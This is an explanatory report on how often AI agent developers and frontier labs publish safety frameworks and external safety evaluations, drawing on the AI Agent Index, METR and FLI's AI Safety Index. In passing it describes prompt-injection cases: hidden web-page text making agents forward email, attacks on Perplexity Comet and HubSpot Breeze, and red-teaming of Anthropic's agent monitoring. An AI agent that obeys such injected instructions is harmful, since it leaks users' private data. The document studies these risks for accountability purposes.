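# External safety evaluation and formal safety policies at AI developers: how common they are and why their absence matters

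## What counts as a safety policy and an external safety evaluation?

A safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it identifies, tests for and limits harm from its systems. An external safety evaluation, also called outside testing, is a safety test of an AI system by people outside the developer. Some developers have both and many have neither. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

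METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed written safety policies in 2023, and the first company tried one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

No authority regulates the terms used for either practice. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute found in *Going pro* (2025) that the work of checking AI systems and vouching for the results is fragmented and largely ad hoc. Companies can mean very different things when they call a product tested, audited or certified, so any count of "evaluated" systems depends on what the people counting accepted as an evaluation.

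### Agents, models and the companies behind them

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI agent is a software system built on a model that plans and takes actions, such as browsing or running code, with limited human involvement. The planning software, memory, tools and permissions around the model are called its scaffold. A model that answers a question about flights is working as a chatbot. The same model works as an agent when it is given a browser, a stored payment card and an instruction to book the cheapest seat. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only once a person acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

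Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) looked for four properties: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions, affects the world with little human mediation, behaves as if pursuing an objective, and plans over many steps. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covered 30 widely used products and turned similar ideas into practical tests, such as whether a product made at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level request and whether it had write access to a computer. It excluded agents confined to one field, such as legal analysis. Even with these tests the boundary is unclear, since a ChatGPT Agent user can go from idle questions to autonomous web actions in one window.

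An agent developer is a company or group that releases an agent, whether or not it made the underlying model. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both. Most agent developers rent a model from one of those three and build only the scaffold themselves. They decide what the agent can access but cannot inspect the model, and the supplier, which knows the model, cannot foresee every setting where customers will use it.

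Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier developers a little differently in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They count a system as frontier if it performs within a year of the state of the art, and a company as a frontier developer if it trains such a model or significantly extends one, which can include building an agentic scaffold. They exclude companies that only integrate what others made. Under this definition, an ambitious agent start-up might or might not count as a frontier developer.

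### What a safety policy contains

The most detailed safety policies are frontier safety frameworks, which name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one triggers. METR's staff compared twelve company policies and found nine recurring elements. Grouped slightly, they come to this:

- the risks covered, usually as threat models, meaning plausible routes from a model's abilities to catastrophic harm (help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the commonest);
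- thresholds, the levels of ability at which one of those risks becomes severe;
- tests that bring out everything the model can do, with a timetable for running them before release, during training and afterwards;
- safeguards, both against misuse of the released product and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work;
- who oversees the process, inside the company and outside it;
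- the conditions under which the company will halt a release, or halt development altogether;
- how and when the company will revise the document.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the safeguards a model needs to its capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then undertakes not to release the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, where for example an expert could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the company must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal advisory group reviews and approves the threat models behind these levels. Bengio and colleagues call such promises if-then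 commitments.

Only nine of the twelve documents on METR's list set capability thresholds, and Cohere's is mostly about topics such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Companies also revise these documents. METR's staff read version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for their December 2025 comparison, but METR's online collection, *Published company policies*, now includes version 3.1.

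A page of general principles, such as a commitment to fairness, transparency and human wellbeing, differs from a safety policy because it does not commit the company to running any test or withholding any product. One rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an outsider could show that the company broke its word. Under a framework like OpenAI's, an outsider could point to a model that crossed a stated level and was sold without the required safeguards, whereas general principles usually contain no commitment specific enough to check in this way.

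A usage policy binds a developer's customers. Anthropic's, for example, forbids them to use its Claude models to pass for a human. That may prevent some harm, but it doesn't require Anthropic to test for anything. Staufer and colleagues recorded usage policies separately from safety frameworks, but they counted any company-wide safety documentation as a framework, so the category includes both Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Casper and colleagues used a still broader category, "safety and/or responsibility policies". A "yes" in either catalogue therefore doesn't establish that a developer has a frontier safety framework.

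### Activities that are easily confused

An internal evaluation is a safety test that the developer designs and runs itself. At frontier developers, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, internal teams typically work in two stages, first assessing what the model can do and then assessing whether the safeguards hold. Nobody else has such complete access to the system, so these tests can go deeper than any others. Their weakness is the position of the people running them. Their employer wants to release the product, and an outsider reading the results has to trust that they looked hard and reported what they found. Most of what the public learns about such tests comes from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a release to describe its tests and known risks. ("Model card" is an older name for much the same document.)

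In an external safety evaluation, outsiders test how the system behaves. The Frontier Model Forum says such work confirms safety claims, adds independence of method and supplies expertise the developer lacks. The developer need not be involved. In *Featured Research*, a running list of METR's work, staff mark each model evaluation as a partnership or as having had no company involvement. The September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was a partnership, while the June 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement. The conclusions an outsider can draw depend heavily on how much access the developer gives, and also on timing. Pre-deployment testing finishes before users get the system, so its results can still change the release. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with continuing access to its systems and staff,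 can follow a system through later changes.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, for example by hunting for inputs that get a model to give harmful instructions. It is an internal evaluation when company staff do it, and an external one when outsiders use it to test the system's behaviour. The target can also be something other than a model. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems Anthropic uses for its own internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since a more patient attacker might have got through.

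Penetration testing is a related, older practice from computer security in which authorised testers simulate a cyberattack on a network or application. The testers look for ways into the computers and do not assess how an AI system behaves when it is running as intended.

An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. For Brundage and colleagues, an auditor examines an organisation's records and activities as well as its technology. An auditor might establish that a company ran every test its own policy requires, and that the right person signed off the release, without testing the model itself. Other writers use the word for something closer to testing. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) use it to mean a formalised evaluation of a model, based on a procedure such as red-teaming. Some outside work falls between the two, such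 as METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

A company can order and scope its own audit even when outsiders carry it out. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the auditing firm BABL AI, sets out the roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work beyond financial accounts. The party that commissions an engagement may be a regulator, a third party or the company under examination.

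Certification to an assurance standard does not test how an AI system behaves. SOC 2 is an independent accountant's report on a company's controls over areas such as security and customer data. People commonly call it a certificate, though strictly it is an opinion. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An assessor can confirm that a company restricts access to its databases, or that it has a process for reviewing AI risks, but neither finding shows how the company's agent will respond to a malicious instruction on a web page.

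### Done, disclosed, adequate

Whether safety work was done, whether the developer disclosed it and whether it was any good are separate questions. Published counts mostly measure only disclosure, because the researchers who compile them rely on websites, system cards and other public documents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues did not test the agents they catalogued. They wrote "None found" where a search turned up nothing, and used "None" only where they could confirm absence. A developer that tests its agent every week but publishes nothing therefore gets the same "None found" as one that has never tested it.

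Disclosure can also make testing look better than it is. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each of nine points, based only on how thoroughly the reports covered each point. A report that admitted nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would earn full marks for review. This is a sensible way to measure openness, but a high score is little evidence of good testing, because a developer can disclose a weak test in full detail. So even a low count of disclosed evaluations, which may leave out undisclosed testing, may overstate how much good testing is done.

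### An invented start-up

Suppose a twelve-person company sells a browser agent that reads a customer's email, books travel and files expense claims. The company rents its model from a frontier developer. Its website has a "Trust and safety" page, where a careful buyer finds four things.

| On the trust page | Who did the work | What they examined | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accountancy firm | Controls over staff access and customer data | Certification to an assurance standard |
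| Penetration test | A security firm | The login page, servers and web application | An outside security test of the infrastructure |
| Bug bounty (payment for reported flaws) | Any researcher who cares to look | Whatever the bounty's rules allow | A standing invitation to find faults |
| Link to the supplier's system card | The model supplier, perhaps with outside testers | The model, in the supplier's own set-up | An evaluation of the model |

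All four are worth having, and in three of them outsiders examine something that belongs to the start-up, but nobody outside the company has set out to learn how the agent behaves. The accountants examined controls, and the security firm looked for a way into the servers. The supplier tested its model before the start-up connected it to anyone's inbox, and its system card cannot cover the start-up's own tools, memory and permissions. Judging the agent by that card would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole system from one of its parts.

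The bug bounty comes closest to an external safety evaluation. If its rules cover manipulated web pages, and a researcher shows that hidden text on a hotel site can make the agent forward the customer's email, the start-up has received an outside finding about its agent. It has still not had an evaluation, because no one agreed to search for such failures systematically or to report unsuccessful attempts. The penetration test could have counted if its scope had been different, because whether a test counts depends on what it examines, not what it is called.

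An external safety evaluation of this agent can be simple. The start-up could give an outside tester the agent as customers use it, with dummy accounts for email and payments, and agree on a list of bad outcomes: money spent without approval, private messages sent to strangers, and bookings cancelled because of instructions on a web page. The tester would then try to produce each outcome and report which attempts succeeded and which failed.

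The start-up's engineers may well have tried some of this themselves. If so, they have done an internal evaluation without disclosing it, and a researcher compiling an index would write "None found". The company has no safety policy either, since nothing on the page commits it to test for anything or to hold back an update. Such a policy would not need thresholds for biological weapons. METR has drafted an illustrative framework for developers below the frontier, and for a product like this a couple of pages might be enough, covering the harms the company worries about, the tests it runs before each update, who can stop a release and which results require them to stop it.

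HubSpot, a business software company, offers a tool called Breeze that lets customers build agents on OpenAI's models. In the 2025 agent index, Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's compliance documents included SOC 2 and a penetration test by a firm called PacketLabs. HubSpot published neither the test's method nor its results, so customers cannot tell whether PacketLabs tested how the agents behave.

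## How many AI agent developers publish safety policies or outside test results?

About half of the best-known AI agents refer to a published safety policy, and outside tests are documented for about one in ten. These figures come from the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue that researchers at MIT, Cambridge and other universities have compiled twice. At the end of 2024, Casper and colleagues found a public safety policy for 13 of 67 systems and published outside testing for 6. A year later, Staufer and colleagues found that 15 of 30 widely used agents referred to a safety framework and 3 had documented outside testing.

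Both editions count what developers disclose. The counts' value as evidence of what developers do depends on which agents the researchers chose, where they looked, and what they recorded when they found nothing.

### The first edition: 67 systems at the end of 2024

Casper and colleagues looked for agents between August 2024 and January 2025 through web searches, academic papers, existing lists of agents, and leaderboards where developers post benchmark scores. They included systems that were clearly more autonomous than ChatGPT was at the time and that people could use as a product or as open-source code. They left out models on their own, tools that did only one narrow job, and most toolkits for building agents. They made a few exceptions for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3. Each named system got one entry, however many versions it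 had.

Fifty of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer, and the others included scientific research assistants and robot controllers. Companies built 49 of the 67, and academic groups built 18.

For each system, the researchers filled in a card with 33 fields. One recorded the developer's safety or responsibility policies, and another recorded whether the developer had run safety evaluations and what they showed. Three more recorded who did any outside red-teaming or similar auditing, what access they had and what they concluded. The researchers then sent the draft cards to the developers for corrections, and 36% replied.

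The AI Agent Index found public safety policies for 13 of its 67 systems (19.4%), internal safety evaluations for 5 (7.5%) and external ones for 6 (9%). Most of the systems with published safety testing came from a few large companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Developers were more likely to release documentation, which was available for 47 of the systems (70.1%), and code, which was available for 33 (49.3%).

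Only one more system had external evaluations than internal ones, and developers may run internal tests without publishing them. The difference is therefore weak evidence that external testing is more common, especially since a company can test its own product more easily than it can bring in outsiders.

These percentages are shares of systems, not developers. Google DeepMind had three systems in the index, and OpenAI and three universities had two each, so the 67 systems came from about 61 developers. If every Google DeepMind and OpenAI system had a policy, the 13 systems with policies came from 10 developers, or 16% of developers compared with 19% of systems. This difference is small, but it is larger in the second edition.

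The 18 academic projects lower the overall figure more, because a university group that puts research code online has little reason to write a corporate safety policy. Casper and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 public policies belonged to companies, so at most 13 of the 49 company systems (26.5%) had one. By the same calculation, at most 6 company systems (12.2%) had external evaluations and at most 5 (10.2%) had internal ones.

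### The second edition: 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025

Staufer and colleagues covered fewer agents in more detail. They asked the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to list significant agents, then checked each of the 95 candidates by hand. Besides passing the tests of agency described earlier, a candidate needed some sign of impact, such as at least 10,000 web searches, at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It could also qualify if its developer belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. The public also had to be able to use the agent for general tasks without writing software. Two experts on the Chinese industry helped to catch omissions.

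Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, using websites, documentation, published papers, demonstration videos and compliance pages. A second person reviewed every entry and found discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350, so the researchers read the public material in much the same way, but this check couldn't detect anything a developer had kept private.

Staufer and colleagues recorded tests of the agent itself, and counted a safety test of the underlying model only if someone had properly related it to the agent. This rule lowers the counts. Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so an agent could have a blank entry even though the model's supplier had tested it thoroughly.

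The researchers sent every company a link to the draft on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January, a four-week period that included the Christmas holidays. Only 23% replied, and only 4 of the 30 cases produced substantive comments. The response rate for the first edition was 36%. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to that edition's inclusion of academic groups, which replied more readily than companies.

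| What the researchers looked for | Agents with it documented (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Compliance with a standard such as SOC 2 | 25 |
| Bug bounty or a channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Safety framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) | 9 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety evaluations | 5 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |
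| Outside testing | 3 |

Only Anthropic's Claude and two OpenAI products, ChatGPT and Codex, had documented outside testing. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study in the same paper, Staufer and colleagues mention only ChatGPT Agent and the Google system, apparently because they counted only cards devoted entirely to an agent.

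Of the 30 agents, 15 had documentation that referred to a safety framework and 10 had no documentation of one. Staufer and colleagues don't explain the other 5, but the developers of those agents probably publish some looser statement about safety. For outside testing, 3 agents had documentation and 23 had no information, which leaves 4 in between.

Claude Code is probably one of those four. Its entry for outside testing cites a red-teaming benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but Anthropic reported the result in the system card for Opus 4.5, its underlying model. HubSpot's Breeze may be another, because its penetration test is unexplained. A strict count of agents with outside testing would be 3, and a very generous one might be 7.

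As in the first edition, these are counts of agents, not developers. The 30 agents come from only 22 developers, according to the list on the Index's website. OpenAI has five, Google three, and Anthropic and Perplexity two each. Staufer and colleagues write that only half of agent developers publish frameworks, but 15 of 30 is half of the agents.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have frameworks, so their ten agents are probably all among the 15 covered by one. If so, the other five agents belong to at most five developers, and at most 8 of the 22 developers (36%) have frameworks. Two of the 22 (9%) have outside testing. Both percentages would be somewhat different if the selection criteria had produced a different set of well-known agents.

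### Why the two editions do not show a trend

The two editions can't be soundly compared to measure change over time, because the researchers studied different kinds of agent and asked different questions. The share of systems with safety policies was 19.4% in the earlier edition and 50% in the later one, while the share with outside testing was about a tenth in both.

The first edition included academic projects and niche tools. The second required general-purpose products with evidence of impact and covered mostly large or well-funded companies, which are more likely to have staff who write safety policies. One way for a company to qualify was to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories promised to publish a safety framework. The share of agents with frameworks would therefore probably have risen between the editions even if no developer had written a new one.

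The questions changed as well. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists 16 new fields, 16 that the researchers adapted from old ones and 9 that they left unchanged. The other 4 of the 45 fields record why each agent qualified. The researchers also dropped 8 old fields. The policy question previously covered safety or responsibility policies, and now covers a safety or trust framework. Staufer and colleagues call their edition "a revision rather than a reiteration" of the first.

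The figures for outside testing are no more informative. Six of 67 and 3 of 30 are both about a tenth, but the first group includes 18 academic projects, and adding Claude Code alone to the second count would raise the share from 10% to 13%. Measuring change would require asking the same questions about the same kinds of agent in both years. In June 2026 the Index's website still listed the 2025 edition as current.

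### Chat, browser and enterprise agents

Staufer and colleagues sorted the 30 agents by how people use them. Twelve are chat agents, assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude Code that can use tools. Five are browser agents, which operate a web browser or the screen of a phone or computer. Thirteen are enterprise agents, which businesses set up on a platform to automate their own work.

All three agents with documented outside testing are chat agents. The other 9 chat agents, all 5 browser agents and all 13 enterprise agents have no clear record of such testing.

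Blank entries are common in every group. Each agent has eight safety fields: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. Of these 240 entries, 135 were blank (56%), compared with 92 of 1,110 (8%) across all the other fields. Developers are fairly open about what an agent does, what it costs and how to use it, but they say far less about safety.

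The paper's figures by type differ from those many people will have seen in the press. The press figures appeared in a February 2026 University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

| | Latest paper | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise agents: safety fields blank | 66% (69 of 104) | 63% |
| Browser agents: safety fields blank | 60% (24 of 40) | 64% |
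| Chat agents: safety fields blank | 44% (42 of 96) | 43% |
| All agents: fields of any kind blank | 227 of 1,350 | 198 of 1,350 |
| Agents with known incidents or security concerns | 8 | 5 |

The researchers presumably revised some entries after the press release, and the paper is the better source. The ranking of browser and enterprise agents is not very reliable, since browser agents have the most gaps in the press release but enterprise agents have the most in the paper. With only five browser agents, a single entry moves their figure by 2.5 percentage points. The difference between chat agents and the other two groups is much larger and appears in both versions.

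Enterprise developers usually present safety as compliance and data security. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up, but don't mention sandboxing. A customer might reasonably assume the vendor has tested the finished agent, while the vendor considers testing the customer's responsibility because the customer configured it.

Chat agents do better partly because this group contains most of the products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they still vary widely. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while two other chat agents, from Moonshot AI and Manus, had information in only one.

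Browser agents have the highest autonomy, typically operating at levels 4 and 5 of the five-level scale that Staufer and colleagues used. The user directs the work at level 1 and only watches at level 5. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents of all types with "frontier levels" of autonomy, and the developers of only 4 disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

### Agents from different countries

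Twenty-one of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies incorporated in China. Two others come from German companies, one from a Norwegian company, and Manus from a company incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

Among the developers of the five Chinese agents, only Z.ai, which makes AutoGLM, had published a safety framework, and only Z.ai cited any compliance standard. A language barrier is unlikely to explain the gap, because two native Chinese speakers reviewed the search, including documents available only in Mandarin. But Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese developers may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

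A chart in the copy of the paper on the Index's website puts the Chinese figure for frameworks at 40%, or two of five, which conflicts with the paper's text. The text is probably right. The same chart shows some kind of framework for 76% of American agents (16 of 21) and 75% of the others (3 of 4), or 19 in all. The researchers found none for 10 of the 30 agents, which leaves 20 with a framework, so the total fits if one Chinese agent has a framework but not if two do.

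Differences in product type complicate the comparison with American companies. All 13 enterprise agents come from American or German developers, while the five Chinese agents are all chat or browser products. Large business customers often ask for certificates such as SOC 2, so a group with many enterprise products will have more compliance documents whatever its nationality. The Chinese group is also so small that one more published framework would raise its share by 20 percentage points.

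### Perplexity Comet

Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. It advertises Comet for jobs such as sorting an inbox, ordering groceries and planning holidays. ChatGPT Agent asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as a purchase, but Comet carries on once given a task. Staufer and colleagues placed it at levels 4 to 5, the highest in the Index.

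The AI Agent Index's entry for Perplexity's *Comet* records "None found" for a safety framework, sandboxing, internal safety results, outside testing and benchmark scores. It does list SOC 2, a bug bounty and defences against prompt injection, an attack in which the agent follows instructions in a web page or email as if they came from its user. Perplexity has also published research on stopping such attacks, but not how well Comet withstands them.

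Outsiders have found security flaws in Comet. Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as commands. Other security researchers built links that extracted data from services connected to the browser. Staufer and colleagues recorded such findings as known incidents but left the entry for outside testing as "None found". In this catalogue, that entry means that the researchers found no documented programme of outside testing, though outsiders may still have tested the agent.

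Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, a profile by a security vendor, describes an audit before Comet's launch in which testers used four prompt-injection techniques to make the agent send out private emails. If that account is accurate, someone tested Comet for the kind of failure that matters most in a browser agent, but the Index's researchers found no record of the test. The audit may have become public only after their cut-off date, or they may have missed it.

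Outsiders also have trouble detecting Comet's activity. Its requests come from the user's internet address, and third parties report that it identifies itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Website owners could provide useful evidence of how agents behave in practice, but only if they can tell agents from people.

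### HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot's customers create Breeze agents by filling in templates, for tasks such as updating customer records or answering questions from a company's files. By default a person must approve an agent's actions, but customers can also set agents to run automatically when something in the database changes, and these can act without approval. Staufer and colleagues rate the setup process at levels 1 to 3 and an agent running on automatic triggers at level 5. They found no documented way to stop one.

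Breeze agents mostly work inside a company's own databases and tools. Staufer and colleagues describe this as a natural sandbox because it limits the harm an agent can do outside the company. But according to Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, the agents accept messages from chat widgets on customers' websites, uploaded PDFs and content from any web page. A harmful instruction hidden in one of those could make an agent alter or reveal records it has permission to use.

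HubSpot uses PurpleLlama, a set of open tools for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, as a layer of protection. Its trust page for *Breeze Agents* relates the product's security controls to three published guides, including the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute. This shows that someone at HubSpot has considered the relevant risks, but buyers can't learn from it how often attacks succeed.

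The PacketLabs penetration test would count as an external safety evaluation if it examined how the agents behave as well as the servers around them. It apparently did so to some extent, since Adversa AI reports that the test found prompt injection "not fully remediated".

### What a blank entry can and cannot show

In the first edition, Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" when they found no information, so readers can't tell whether a developer had confirmed it did no testing or had said nothing. Staufer and colleagues labeled the two cases separately, but most of the missing safety information they counted was labeled "None found".

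People who summarise the Index often miss this distinction. On the Index's home page, Staufer and colleagues write that 23 of 30 agents "have no third-party testing", which implies that no testing took place. In the paper, they write that 23 have no third-party testing *information*. The University of Cambridge press release refers to developers "withholding" evidence of their safety practices, which implies that the evidence exists. The researchers did not establish either claim.

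The researchers asked developers for comments, but only four companies gave substantive ones for the second edition, so they relied almost entirely on their own searches for the rest. A company's failure to reply is weak evidence about its safety practices. An email from unknown academics in mid-December may never have reached anyone who knew about safety testing, and a company's lawyers may discourage replies.

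It is still reasonable to read many of the blanks as a lack of testing. Companies like to publicise good news. Twenty-five of the 30 agents came with documented compliance standards and nine with capability benchmarks, so a company that had passed a demanding outside safety test would have had good reason to mention it. Staufer and colleagues also sent each company a draft showing the blank, which a company that had been tested could have corrected by sending one link.

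The main argument against publishing test reports is that a detailed account of how testers broke into an agent could help an attacker do the same, especially if the developer hasn't fixed the problem. Enterprise vendors may also share reports with customers under confidentiality agreements instead of publishing them. Publishing the scope and general findings without the attack details would address most of the security concern, but a cautious company may prefer to publish nothing.

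The Comet and Breeze cases suggest that some developers may withhold test results because they were bad. In both cases, Adversa AI describes a test that found weaknesses, but the Index's researchers did not find the results. These are only two cases, both described by a vendor with an interest in drawing attention to security problems, so they can't show how common this is. They do show that undisclosed testing is not necessarily reassuring. If developers publish good results and withhold bad ones, the published results will make agents look safer than they are.

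Filled-in entries can also mislead. Casper and colleagues decided against making the first edition of the index a scorecard partly because they worried that developers would game it by disclosing a little, selectively, to avoid looking bad. A company could fill the outside-testing field by naming a security firm without describing what the firm did. HubSpot's entry looks much like that, whatever the company's reasons.

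Some of the 135 blanks may not be failures to disclose. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, and an agent may have a blank there because it has had no publicly known incidents. Eight agents had documented incidents, so this could explain at most 22 of the blanks. Excluding the field would leave at least 113 blanks among 210 entries, or 54% instead of 56%.

The blanks are most useful for judging whether buyers, regulators and others outside the company can check how an agent was tested. It makes little difference here whether a developer did no testing or kept its testing private. Either way, a business choosing a browser agent for its staff has no results to compare, and a researcher investigating an accident can't find out whether the developer knew about the weakness beforehand.

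The figure of 3 of 30 is only a minimum for how much formal outside testing actually happens, and the Index gives no maximum. Its researchers also know less about small developers than about large ones. One online directory that Staufer and colleagues consulted lists over 600 "agentic" products, most of which would not meet the second edition's requirements for popularity or company value. The first edition included more obscure systems, so its upper limit of 26.5% for company safety policies is probably a better guide to the wider market than the second edition's 50%, despite being a year older.

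## How common are safety policies and outside tests among frontier developers?

Of nine leading AI model developers, five publish a frontier safety framework and four name outsiders who tested their flagship model before release. These figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is updated about twice a year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do both. xAI has a framework but names no outside testers, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral do neither. Both practices are more common among these nine developers than among the makers of well-known agents, of whom at most 36% have a framework and 9% have documented outside testing.

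### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its views affect what it measures. One of the 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

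The institute's staff chose the nine companies partly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and they kept DeepSeek for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten then. Without DeepSeek and Mistral, the only European company, five of the remaining seven have frameworks and four have outside testing.

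The staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, company policies, research papers and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They arranged the evidence into grading sheets that compare the companies on each indicator.

Seven outside experts graded the companies from these sheets. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Each reviewer gave letter grades in some of six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The staff averaged the reviewers' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28,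 Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1.

Each grade is an average of a few expert opinions, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The grading sheets are better evidence because anyone can check an entry against the company's own documents, though the staff had to assume those documents were truthful.

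### Which companies have a framework

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised their frameworks in April 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025.

The five companies set very different thresholds for harm. Anthropic has a compliance framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, that covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. xAI's framework covers malicious uses that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind gives no figures. A cyberattack on infrastructure that killed 500 people would meet Anthropic's and xAI's thresholds but not OpenAI's.

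xAI's document is also a doubtful case. It sets numerical thresholds for two kinds of risk, but according to the Future of Life Institute it doesn't link them to particular safeguards, or name anyone with authority to act when a model crosses one. Excluding it for that reason would reduce the count to four of nine. Those four have problems of their own. Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds for chemical and biological risks, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers criticised all four companies for weakening earlier promises to pause.

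The grades for safety frameworks don't reliably show which companies have one. xAI, which has a framework, received a D, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which don't, each received a D-. Reviewers gave the two Chinese companies some credit for their dedicated safety teams.

Staufer and colleagues did record a safety framework for Z.ai in the AI Agent Index, probably because they used a broader category than the institute, whose staff looked for a framework covering the most severe risks.

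DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all signed safety commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The commitments include setting baselines for acceptable risk and assessing how people could abuse AI in high-risk settings, but none of the three companies has published its own framework. The institute's staff suggest that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary policies because they look to regulators for direction. That explains only part of the difference, since the staff also found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks.

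### The Seoul commitments

Mistral, a French company, promised to publish a framework and hasn't done so. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that governments and companies announced at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The signatories undertook to:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, in a form that lets people assess whether a model has crossed them;
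- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they can't.

Sixteen companies signed at the summit, including seven of the nine in the AI Safety Index (all but Alibaba and DeepSeek). Five of those seven have since published a framework. Mistral has not and, according to the institute, neither has Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu.

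Companies outside the Index also publish frameworks. They must account for at least seven of the twelve policies that METR's staff compared in December 2025. Twelve is the best available count, though it is almost a year old.

Publishing a document doesn't necessarily fulfil the pledge. The three policies on METR's list without capability thresholds could still comply, because the Seoul text lets a company base its thresholds on other things, such as estimated risk or the setting in which people will use the model. More generally, outsiders often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The institute's reviewers found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so it is unclear what evidence would oblige a company to strengthen its safeguards.

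### Who tested which model

The Future of Life Institute looked for outside testing of one flagship model from each company.

| Company and model | Outside organisations named | Deepest access given | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release versions, including the model's full written reasoning | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US CAISI, UK AISI | A version without refusal training or filters | Two to three weeks |
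| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | The model with safety filters off | Two to three weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | A version without refusal training or filters | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to the company | None | None |
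| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | Not stated | Not stated |
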